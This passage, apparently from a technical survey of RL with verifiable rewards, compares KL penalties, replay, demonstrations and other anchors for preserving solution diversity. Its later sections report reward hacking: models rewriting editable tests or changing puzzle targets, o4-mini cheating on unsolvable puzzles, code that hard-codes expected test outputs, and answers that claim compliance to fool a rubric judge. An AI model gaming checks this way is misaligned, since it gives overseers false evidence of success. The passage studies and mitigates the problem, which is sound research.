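Clipping raised mathematics scores by about one point and preserved most of the models' ability to follow instructions. Without the instruction-following test, clipping's advantage on tests outside mathematics shrinks from 4.2 to 1.6 points for Qwen and from 8.8 to 3.7 for Llama. The benefit also depends on clipping from the start. When a period of ordinary supervised training came first, the clipped Qwen model scored 55.1 on instruction following before RL, compared with 73.0 when clipping was used from the start.

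This is good evidence that clipping preserves a skill that RL doesn't restore, but weaker evidence that it prevents the problem in Aphale and Liu's experiment. Zhu and colleagues started RL from the checkpoints with the best mathematics scores rather than from overtrained ones, and they reported average accuracy rather than pass@k at a large k.

### Rare behaviour and average accuracy

Demonstrations can teach a model to solve problems for which RLVR alone finds no reward. When Yan and colleagues trained a Llama model on a hard set of mathematics problems, its reward fell to zero under ordinary RL and rose under LUFFY. In the corrected comparison, the supervised Llama model began RL with a 60% success rate, which also supports this conclusion. Both results measure only overall success, so they don't show which methods the model learned or whether it kept the ones it already had.

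RL can also remove a behaviour that a model was taught beforehand. For example, ordinary RL eliminated the tool use that Su, Wang and colleagues had taught their visual model. Supervised training followed by RL can therefore produce strong accuracy even if the model loses something the demonstrations taught.

A supervised loss that continues during RL could prevent this. Take the earlier agent with a ten-step procedure that succeeds 60% of the time and a shortcut that succeeds 70% of the time. If every prompt also has a demonstration of the procedure, with weight α, the procedure's share x changes at the rate

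d/dt log(x / (1 − x)) = 2(1 − x) × (α − 0.10x)

Without the supervised loss, the procedure disappears. With α = 0.05, it settles at 50% of rollouts, and with α = 0.10 or more, it appears in all of them. Keeping it at 50% lowers the success rate from 70% to 65%.

A method that uses demonstrations only after failure, such as HPT, would offer much less protection. When the shortcut succeeds 70% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in fewer than one group in 10,000, so HPT would almost never train on the demonstration. This rule makes sense for learning to solve new problems, but it removes the supervised loss from problems where one successful method displaces another.

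The experiments in this section don't test this prediction, because they don't track a particular rare behaviour through RL. The loss of such a behaviour would also be hard to detect in their average scores. In the earlier example of a behaviour needed on 1% of prompts, losing it completely lowered average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while the corrected baseline's average varied by 0.3 points between seeds.

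## KL penalties and other ways to hold a model near its earlier behaviour

A KL penalty needs only a copy of an earlier model, not the example answers that a supervised loss requires. In theory, the penalty exactly preserves the earlier model's balance between equally rewarded solutions, but the usual penalty weights are too small to do this in practice. Larger weights can stop the model from mastering problems it rarely solves.

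### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

With R(y) for the reward and π₀ for the reference model, training with a KL penalty maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for log π₀ and substitute the result into the KL term. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, the objective then becomes

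β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. The ratio between any two answers a and b at this optimum is

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

If two solutions have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. The toy policy starts with solution A at 30%, solution B at 10% and failure at 60%, so A and B keep their 3-to-1 ratio for every value of β. The weight β only affects the probability of failure. With β = 1, the optimum is 48% A, 16% B and 36% failure. With β = 0.1, it is 75% A, 25% B and less than 0.01% failure.

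Small differences in reward can greatly change the ratio of A's probability to B's. If A earns 0.1 more than B, the ratio is multiplied by e¹ ≈ 2.7 when the KL weight β is 0.1, and by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 when β is 0.01. At DeepSeek-R1's weight of 0.001, a gap of 0.01 also multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Such gaps arise when developers give partial credit or deduct points for long answers.

### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

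GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the KL-regularised objective itself causes mode collapse. With a low KL weight β and equal verifiable rewards, they say, the optimum tends to be concentrated on one region, so even a perfect optimiser would end up with little variety. D'Aliberti and colleagues hold instead that right-or-wrong rewards do not favour any mode.

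When correct answers earn equal rewards, the formula supports d'Aliberti and colleagues. The optimum is exactly as concentrated across correct answers as the reference model, so PCMD stays at 0.375 in the toy policy. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves note that RL leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged. If A is 1,000 times as likely as B under the reference model, it is also 1,000 times as likely at the optimum, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. This explains why a narrow model stays narrow, but not why diversity falls during training, as it did in ModeBench. GX-Chen and colleagues' stronger claim holds when correct answers earn different rewards, because a small β then makes an answer with a slightly higher reward nearly certain.

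*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. But that probability can be very small. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the toy policy would give B about once for every 66,000 times it gave A.

The optimum also says little about a training run of ordinary length. For a policy with one logit per outcome, the penalty changes the logit of outcome i by

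β × π(i) × [KL(π‖π₀) − log(π(i) / π₀(i))]

The penalty's push on an outcome, like the policy gradient's, is multiplied by the outcome's current probability. When the toy policy is at 80% A, 10% B and 10% failure, the reward increases the log of the A-to-B ratio by 0.07 per step, and the penalty reduces it by 0.36 × β. The penalty stops A's lead from growing only if β is above 0.19. With β = 0.001, it cancels about half a percent of that growth.

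Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did, also moves the optimum. If the ratio has reached 8 to 1 when the reference is replaced, the new optimum will also have a ratio of 8 to 1.

### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), is called reverse KL. It averages over the policy's own answers, so an answer that the policy has stopped giving hardly enters the calculation. Forward KL swaps the two distributions:

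KL(π₀‖π) = the average of log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π₀

Since the reference model π₀ is fixed, training can lower KL(π₀ ‖ π) only by raising the average of log π(y | x) over the reference model's answers. This is the same as minimising a supervised loss on those answers, apart from any averaging over answer length. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states the same equivalence for supervised training in general. Developers can sample the answers once, before RL, and train on the stored text without running the reference model again.

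Researchers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". Dropping B adds only 0.29 to the reverse KL, as calculated earlier, whereas the forward KL grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero.

The table shows how hard each penalty pushes on B in the toy policy, before multiplication by β.

| A / B / failure | Reverse KL | Forward KL, all reference answers | Forward KL, correct reference answers |
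|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | +0.06 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 95% / 4% / 1% | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.21 |
| 99.8% / 0.1% / 0.1% | +0.006 | +0.10 | +0.25 |

When B has almost disappeared, reverse KL has little effect on it, while forward KL has the strongest effect. But forward KL on all of the reference model's answers also pushes the model back toward the reference model's failures. When A is at 80%, it pushes the failure logit up by 0.50. Storing only correct answers avoids this, and the penalty then resembles replay weighted by how often the reference model gave each solution.

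Forward KL doesn't make the solutions equally common either. When developers combine it with a reward, the optimum, given in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), is

π\*(y) = β × π₀(y) / (Z − R(y))

where Z is again a normalising constant. Equal rewards still preserve the 3-to-1 ratio. A reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01 multiplies A's advantage over B by 34 in the toy policy, far less than 22,000 but enough to leave B at 1%. This bears out GX-Chen and colleagues' warning that adding forward KL to a reward may not cover every mode. It also leaves more failures, 5.8% at β = 0.1 compared with less than 0.01% under reverse KL.

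Experiments disagree on whether forward or reverse KL works better, so the direction alone doesn't determine how well a penalty works. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and suggests that forward KL kept the model too random. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL, but the reference was a distribution derived from the current policy rather than an earlier model.

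### DPH-RL: forward KL on problems the model has mastered

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduce DPH-RL, a method that relies on stored reference answers. Before RL, they sample eight answers to each training prompt. If at least six are correct (seven for Qwen models), they treat the prompt as mastered and sample one more answer, which they store if it is correct. They then train on the other prompts with ordinary RL and no penalty, and on the mastered prompts with only a divergence loss on the stored answers.

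One version, DPH-F, uses forward KL. The other, DPH-JS, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. DPH-JS exerts no push on a stored answer while the answer is as likely as it was before RL. The push peaks when the probability has dropped to about 30% of its original value and falls to about a sixth of that peak at 1%, so DPH-JS is better at slowing a drop in an answer's probability than at reversing one.

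The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL database queries. Bird is the test set for the training task, and Spider contains queries for other databases. The last column measures forgetting by averaging pass@k over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64. "Greedy" means accuracy when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
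|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Models trained with either version of DPH-RL learned the task at least as well as those trained with the alternatives and lost almost none of their mathematical ability, although the stored answers contained only SQL. The gain on the task itself was smaller. On Bird, DPH-RL beat the untrained model at pass@8, but so did reverse KL, and every method in the table fell below the untrained model at pass@16.

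The comparison with reverse KL doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because DPH-RL also stops rewarding the mastered prompts. Li, Zhou and colleagues provide a better test with α-divergences, which lie between reverse and forward KL. As they raised α from 0.2 to 0.8, moving towards forward KL, pass@16 rose from 80.1 to 83.6 on Spider and from 69.1 to 70.4 on Bird. This supports the view that forward KL preserves more, at least in this setup.

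DPH-RL again had higher averages than GRPO after training on mathematics, but the evidence is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k over seven tests was 65.4 before RL, 67.7 after GRPO and 70.4 after DPH-F. Most of the difference between GRPO and DPH-F comes from AIME 2024, where DPH-F solved five more of the 30 problems. Without that test, DPH-F's average lead over GRPO is 0.3 points. For Llama, the average fell from 55.1 to 51.8 after GRPO, but only to 54.4 after DPH-F.

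The choice of which prompts count as mastered involves a trade-off between pass@16 and greedy accuracy. When the researchers counted only prompts solved in all eight attempts, 692 of 8,958 qualified. They stored all eight answers to each, and pass@16 was 73.5 on Bird and 87.2 on Spider. Applying both losses to every prompt raised these figures to 76.6 and 90.3, but greedy accuracy on Bird dropped to 57.4, below GRPO's. The recommended setting therefore does not anchor the model on difficult prompts, where a rare correct solution is easiest to lose. None of these measurements counts solution modes, so the results show that DPH-RL preserves the ability to solve problems, but not whether it preserves several ways of solving each one.

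### A stronger KL penalty compared with replay

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether a sufficiently strong reverse KL penalty could replace their equal replay of stored solutions. They trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen model with Dr. GRPO and six penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3. Averaged over the three tasks where they could measure diversity before training, a stronger penalty preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8. At the same level of diversity, replay had the higher pass@8.

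The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task and method | PCMD | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients, KL with β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Ingredients, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Algebra, KL with β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Algebra, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On the ingredients task, the KL penalty did better than replay on both measures. The untrained model already had a PCMD of 0.91, and the penalty kept the trained model at about 14 effective solutions, versus just over two with replay. The penalty also did better on Python, where the untrained model was similarly varied. On graph colouring, replay gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the six penalty weights.

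A strong KL penalty can limit how much a model improves. Under the formula for the optimum, β = 0.3 caps the increase in the odds of a correct answer at a factor of e^(1/0.3) ≈ 28. A problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time can therefore reach a success rate of at most 22%, however long training lasts. With β = 0.1, the limit is above 99%. A strong penalty suits tasks where the reference model already gives many different correct answers, while replay can also preserve solutions that the model discovers during training.

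Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, found a similar drawback when they trained three models on mathematics. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO lowered average pass@1 for all three. It raised pass@k (with k at 16 or 256, depending on the test) for two of them but lowered it from 76.6 to 75.1 for the third, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Rewarding the rarer answers in a sample

Other methods change how training treats the current rollouts. They can make a rare solution more common while it still appears in them, but they cannot directly restore one that has disappeared.

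Entropy control adds a bonus for randomness in individual choices, which doesn't guarantee variety in the outcomes. In one grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, with equal rewards. Picking evenly among the paths would give A 83% of the time. A model trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both outcomes early on, but ended up reaching A nearly 100% of the time.

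Sinha and colleagues' own remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by its probability. With perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the logit of outcome i changes at the rate

R(i) − π(i) × (sum of the rewards of all outcomes)

For the toy policy, this pushes A up by 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.40 and B up by 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.80. Training would stop when A and B each reach 50%, whatever their starting ratio.

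A real run has to estimate the probabilities from a group of rollouts. In a group of eight, an outcome that appears once gets an estimate of 1/8, so its reward can grow at most eightfold. If its true probability is 1%, it is missing from 92% of groups and gets no reward from them.

Even so, the method worked well on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same data and a program can list them all. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that the trained models found, averaged over five seeds. FlowRL is a form of distribution matching, which trains a policy to give each answer with probability proportional to its reward instead of maximising average reward.

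| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but they reflect both accuracy and variety, since a model that gives more valid answers also tends to find more hypotheses. They also depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the share ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated probabilities, and the table shows the best of these.

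ModeBench includes a similar method, GAPO, which reweights correct rollouts by how common their mode is in the group. It raised average PCMD by 0.225 over Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.320 for Re:Max, which combines replay with MaxRL. GAPO did best on ingredients, with a gain of 0.653. Reweighting the current sample can therefore be very effective when the model still produces many solutions.

FlowRL's weak results don't rule out other kinds of distribution matching. *MaD-RL* (2026) compares how often answers occur in a model's rollouts with how often they should occur, which developers must know. For reasoning problems, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead approximates forward KL using a target built from the sampled group. This target can balance the solutions in the group, but it omits any solution that wasn't sampled.

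GX-Chen and colleagues correct the optimum itself with MARA, a method that raises the reward of good answers the reference model is unlikely to give. To make A and B equally common at the optimum, B needs a bonus of β × log 3, or 0.11 at β = 0.1. They report greater diversity without a loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. Like the other methods here, MARA can't help a policy that never samples B, because that policy never receives the bonus.

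### Returning to an earlier model

The remaining methods take their alternatives from an earlier model instead of the current sample. In anchored policy optimisation, Wang and colleagues use the reference model's eight most likely tokens at each position. When a rollout fails, the update lowers the probability of the token that was sampled and raises the combined probability of the others in this set. Correct rollouts get the ordinary update, so the policy can still concentrate probability on them.

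For Llama-3.2-3B, average pass@k fell from 55.1 before training to 43.8 after GRPO. Anchoring raised it to 47.1, recovering 3.3 of the 11.3 points lost. A KL penalty gave almost the same pass@k, 47.0, but its pass@1 was 22.0, compared with 25.1 for GRPO alone and 25.5 with anchoring.

The partial recovery fits the update rule, which raises each token in the set in proportion to its current probability, so a token at 10% is raised a hundred times as much as one at 0.1%. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it keeps the ranking among the alternatives. But it also means the method mostly strengthens tokens that are still likely under the policy, even though the set comes from the reference model.

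*EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the policy as the reference for its KL penalty. This penalty resists sudden changes, but if a solution's probability declines slowly under the policy, it also declines under the reference. The penalty therefore gives less protection against gradual loss than one with a fixed reference would.

Developers can also interpolate between two checkpoints by averaging their parameters after training. This can bring back a solution that the later checkpoint has almost lost, because the earlier one still produces it. In the toy policy, averaging the logits from the start of training with those at 99% accuracy gives 79% A, 9% B and 12% failure. This raises B from 4% but lowers accuracy from 99% to 88%. Stopping training when the policy first reached 88% would have left B at about 10%, so interpolation is slightly worse than stopping early here. Language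 models may behave differently. A fair test would compare the interpolated model's diversity with that of an earlier checkpoint of equal accuracy.

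## Whether supervised losses and other anchors reduce reward hacking

An anchor reduces reward hacking only if it favours honest answers over hacks, and most anchors do not distinguish between them. A loss on verified rollouts trains the model on everything the verifier accepted, including hacks, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model that may already hack. The studies of replay and demonstrations described earlier report accuracy and sometimes variety, but not hack rates. Klear-Reasoner states only a belief that its supervised loss helps. More direct evidence comes from supervised training before RL, where a small number of bad examples greatly increased hacking.

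### How a supervised loss acts on a hack

If solution A in the toy policy is honest and the rarer solution B is a hack, RLVR alone shrinks the hack's share of the accepted answers. Adding a supervised loss on current successes makes the more common answer dominate the accepted answers sooner, whether that answer is honest or a hack. These predictions come from original calculations, not experiments.

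Equal replay counteracts this decline because it preserves rare hacks as well as rare solutions. With enough training, the hack and the honest solution each make up half of the accepted answers.

The harm from replaying a hack depends on how many valid answers the buffer holds for the same problem. With the faulty verifier that accepts an uncoloured graph, the empty answer gets one seventh of the replay for a triangle if the model has found all six valid colourings. On a harder graph, the empty answer gets half of the replay if the model has found one valid colouring, and all of it if the model has found none. Replay would therefore repeat hacks most often on the problems that the model is worst at.

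Demonstrations that someone has checked independently of the verifier don't have this defect. They compete with the hack, but they leave its reward unchanged. Suppose an honest method passes the verifier 60% of the time and a hack always passes. With a demonstration of the honest method on every prompt, weighted by α, the earlier formula for a procedure and a shortcut gives

d/dt log(x / (1 − x)) = 2(1 − x) × (α − 0.40x)

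where x is the share of rollouts that use the honest method. With α = 0.10, x settles at 25%, so the model solves the task 15% of the time. Removing the hack completely takes a weight of at least 0.40. If both methods always passed, any positive weight would eventually remove the hack. Demonstrations are therefore strong against a hack that earns no more than honest work and weak against one that earns much more. Repairing the verifier would remove the hack's advantage altogether.

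### A KL penalty on a problem the model cannot solve

At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, hacks make up the same share of a prompt's accepted answers as under the reference model, whatever the KL weight β. If the reference model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and hacks it 0.01% of the time, hacks make up about 0.1% of the accepted answers before and after training.

If the model cannot solve a problem honestly, however, the hack is the only answer that earns a reward, and only the penalty limits it. The optimum multiplies the hack's odds by e^(1/β). The table applies this formula to three prompts, each with a single kind of accepted answer.

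| β | Hack, 0.01% before RL | Honest solution, 1% before RL | Honest solution, 10% before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 60% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 22% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 7% | 45% |

A weight of 0.5 suppresses the hack, but it also limits the model to 45% on a problem it originally solved 10% of the time. A weight of about 0.2 blocks most of the hacking and still allows a good deal of learning. This compromise is possible only because the hack starts at least a hundred times rarer than the honest solutions. An empty answer with a reference probability of 1% would rise exactly as the honest solution in the third column does. The weights in *DeepSeekMath* (0.04) and *DeepSeek-R1* (0.001) are too small to stop the hack in this example.

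Hacking can therefore become common overall even if its share of accepted answers doesn't change on any single problem. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and can't solve another, and produces a hack 0.01% of the time on each. Hacks make up 0.2% of all accepted answers before training and 41% at the optimum for β = 0.1, because the unsolvable problem goes from almost no accepted answers to many, all of them hacks. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect in their multiplication task, where the pooled share of hacks rose by 5.7 percentage points although the share on each prompt stayed fixed.

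Staying near the reference model can preserve a hack that training would otherwise reduce. In the toy policy, ordinary gradient steps cut hack B to 4% of the accepted answers, while the KL optimum keeps it at 25%. In a similar example from Moya and colleagues, a penalty holds the ratio between two accepted answers at its reference value. If the policy has come to favour the correct answer more than the reference does, restoring that ratio brings errors back.

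They also derive a guarantee that doesn't require training to reach the optimum. If training starts at the reference model with pass rate p₀ and follows the exact gradient, the probability of hacking can change by at most

√((1 − p₀) / (2β))

For p₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this bound is 1.58, which sets no limit because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points requires β = 25. At the usual weights, the bound therefore guarantees nothing, although a KL penalty may work much better than this in a particular run.

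Smaller training steps also keep a model closer to its starting point. Li and colleagues tested three learning rates with a verifier that accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt. Training at all three rates ended with almost the same verifier reward, but the average share of hacks barely changed at the lowest rate and rose by 60 percentage points at three times that rate. A developer choosing between these runs by reward would have had no reason to prefer the lower rate.

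### Why an anchor needs information about correctness

Moya and colleagues extend the earlier result that the training record cannot reveal hacks. They prove that no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. If the hacks and the correct answers swapped roles, the record would stay the same, and so would the correction. A correction that makes hacks less likely in one case therefore makes correct answers less likely in the other.

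This rules out a guarantee for every possible pattern of verifier errors, but a correction may still succeed on a particular task. The limit applies to KL penalties because the reference model provides no correctness labels. It also applies to a supervised loss on the model's own verified rollouts, because only the verifier was used to select them. Demonstrations can avoid the limit if another source has confirmed that they are correct.

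In 2024, Zhihan Liu and colleagues argued that a supervised loss acts as an "adversarial regulariser" against overoptimisation, the preference-training counterpart of reward hacking. A reward model is estimated from a limited set of human comparisons, and many reward functions fit those comparisons about equally well. Their algorithm trains the policy against an unfavourable choice among these functions. This is equivalent to using an ordinary preference loss plus a supervised loss that imitates answers from a baseline distribution. The supervised loss thus discourages answers whose high reward is based on little data.

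The result doesn't carry over directly to RLVR, because the verifier is a fixed program that developers don't estimate from comparisons. One could adapt the theorem by letting an adversary choose which accepted answers are wrong. If that choice is unrestricted, the adversary will declare every answer wrong except those already known to be correct, and the best policy will copy the known answers without using the verifier. A useful version of the theorem would need to limit where the verifier can err, for example by bounding its error rate on answers similar to the demonstrations.

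### A few hacks in the supervised data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on supervised data and hacking. The researchers placed the Countdown arithmetic game in two program files. One contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the model's expression, and the other contains the test that checks the expression. The model can edit both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test to always pass. A separate check against the original puzzle gives the true reward, which the researchers used only for evaluation.

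They first trained eight open models directly with GRPO, rewarding them for passing the editable test and following the format. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the actual puzzles.

The researchers then tested the effect of supervised training before RL. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. O4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2% of the remaining examples, or roughly 190, were hacks. The researchers trained the models on this set for five passes, then ran RL on new puzzles.

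Hacking was close to zero when RL began, but in several models it became common within 100 steps. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the puzzles when it always chose its most probable next token, and 85.0% with ordinary sampling. It had not learned to hack under RL alone. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

The examples also influenced which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, whereas the smaller Qwen model, which had learned to hack through RL alone, always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues describe the 7B model's behavior as a form of mode collapse around the hack.

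The researchers trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, to separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of the amount of data. Higher shares made hacking start earlier. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three shares, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly half with the higher ones. That 19% rate is well below the 60% that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B reached with RL alone. This hints that mostly clean demonstrations can limit hacking, but the two runs differed in other ways and the researchers do not compare them.

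The most useful control removed the hacks from the full dataset and repeated the same RL. Hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then stayed near zero, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. The roughly 190 bad examples therefore caused the hacking. But the control doesn't show that clean supervised training protects against hacking, because this model hadn't hacked without supervised training either. One could test this by giving clean demonstrations to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which did learn to hack on its own.

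These results also suggest a risk in using replay. Khalifa and colleagues kept every example that passed the test, as a replay buffer does when it stores the rollouts that a verifier accepts. In their experiment, the supervised loss stopped before RL began. A loss that continued during RL would keep training the model on the hacks, but also on the honest solutions, which made up nearly 99% of the data.

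The learned hacking partly carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and used another model to identify solutions that just hard-coded the expected values. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with this hack rose from 3% before training to 38% after RL. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after supervised training and 17% after RL, so most of the increase came from RL. Human labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of the judging model.

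### Copying answers compared with correcting the model's own

Demonstrations can encourage hacking even if none of them is an outright hack. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for RL on open-ended science and health questions. The reward came from a language model that checked each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of things the answer should contain. This setup is therefore not strictly RLVR, and such a judge can accept a claim that a program would ignore.

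In the supervised version, a larger teacher model wrote answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the student learned to copy them without the rubric. In the alternative, on-policy distillation (OPD), the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each token. The teacher again had the rubric in its prompt. The student therefore learned to continue from its own text rather than from the teacher's. Both versions then went through GRPO with the same judge.

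On science questions from the RubricHub dataset, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers after supervised training and 600 steps of RL, compared with 1.7% after OPD and the same number of RL steps. The flagged answers referred to the rubric or praised their own correctness, structure or length. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the supervised model wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. The OPD model gave an actual derivation and scored 0.648.

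Keyword matching can flag harmless phrases, so the researchers had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with an instruction not to reward mere claims of correctness. The supervised model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the OPD model's from 0.894 to 0.889. The phrases had therefore replaced content in many of the supervised model's answers.

The size of the damage is less certain. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, a different judge graded all answers and had to quote supporting text. On the same dataset, the three-billion-parameter student scored 0.682 with supervised training followed by RL and 0.735 with OPD and RL. The seven-billion-parameter student scored 0.815 and 0.829. These gaps are much smaller than the one between 0.404 and 0.889, so the judge or the choice of checkpoint must matter a great deal. RL alone scored lower than supervised training followed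 by RL, at 0.620 for the smaller student and 0.651 for the larger.

The experiment doesn't establish why the supervised model hacked. The teacher wrote its answers to satisfy a rubric, and the student may have copied phrases that sounded compliant without learning the science behind them. Another possible cause is that supervised training lowered the student's token entropy, at least on the health questions. Training a student on answers from a teacher that had no rubric, then running RL with the same search for telltale phrases, would help separate these causes.

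Like *Countdown-Code*, this study tests supervised training before RL, so it provides no direct evidence about using a supervised loss during RL. Both studies show that this earlier training can leave a weakness that RL then exploits, even when the model's scores look good before RL begins.

### A KL penalty compared with a likelihood check

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, varied the weight of a KL penalty and measured the damage that the verifier missed. They studied requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required number of keywords. The program checks only the constraints, so an answer can pass without addressing the request. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained a topic when given only the request, but replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" when the prompt also asked for exactly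 five numbers. Three judge models rated the quality of the first answer 9.33 out of 10 and the second 2.00.

The researchers' method, CALIF, adds a check on whether an answer is a plausible reply to the request. Before RL, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF then calculates how likely each answer is under the reference model given only the request, averaged over tokens. These two values form a range:

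- A rollout within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint.
- A rollout below the range gets only the ordinary reward.
- A rollout above the range gets nothing.

The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench, a test with constraints of this type. The second column is the percentage of prompts on which the model satisfied the constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

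| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward, KL weight 0.001 | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Verifier reward, KL weight 0.05 | 23.0 | 3.98 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 |
| Bonus for high likelihood, with no range | 36.8 | 1.91 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 |

A KL weight of 0.05 prevented the loss of quality but also almost all of the learning. CALIF kept about a third of ordinary RLVR's gain in satisfied constraints without lowering quality. The results were similar across five model configurations. Ordinary RLVR raised the average share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96, while CALIF raised the share to 34.6% and quality to 4.59.

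At β = 0.05, the formula for the optimum would allow a near-perfect pass rate on almost any prompt, so the small gain must come from the course of training rather than from the limit set by the KL penalty. IFBench also includes constraints that were not in the training data, so the model may have improved more on its training prompts. A measured trade-off like this one is more useful than the optimum for choosing a penalty weight.

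The failed variants show that an anchor can introduce a new reward hack. When the researchers simply rewarded high likelihood, the model wrote long, repetitive answers because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The upper limit in CALIF removes this incentive.

The quality ratings measure reward hacking only indirectly, since some loss of quality may come from the constraints themselves. Yoon and colleagues partly address this by looking at prompts where the untrained model failed the constraints and the trained one passed. Quality on these prompts fell by 2.05 points under ordinary RLVR and by 0.28 under CALIF. On three other tests of instruction following, CALIF improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary RLVR did so in 14 of 45. CALIF relies on the reference model already answering requests well, which is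 often true of ordinary questions but not of problems that RL is supposed to teach it to solve.

### Avoiding sharp optima

Gradient regularisation limits hacking without a reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often lie on narrow peaks, where a small change in the model causes a large change in reward. They therefore maximise

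average reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

The second term is large where the reward changes quickly with the parameters, so it steers training towards flatter regions. The method estimates this term's effect from the difference between two gradients, one calculated at the current parameters and the other after a small shift along the first gradient.

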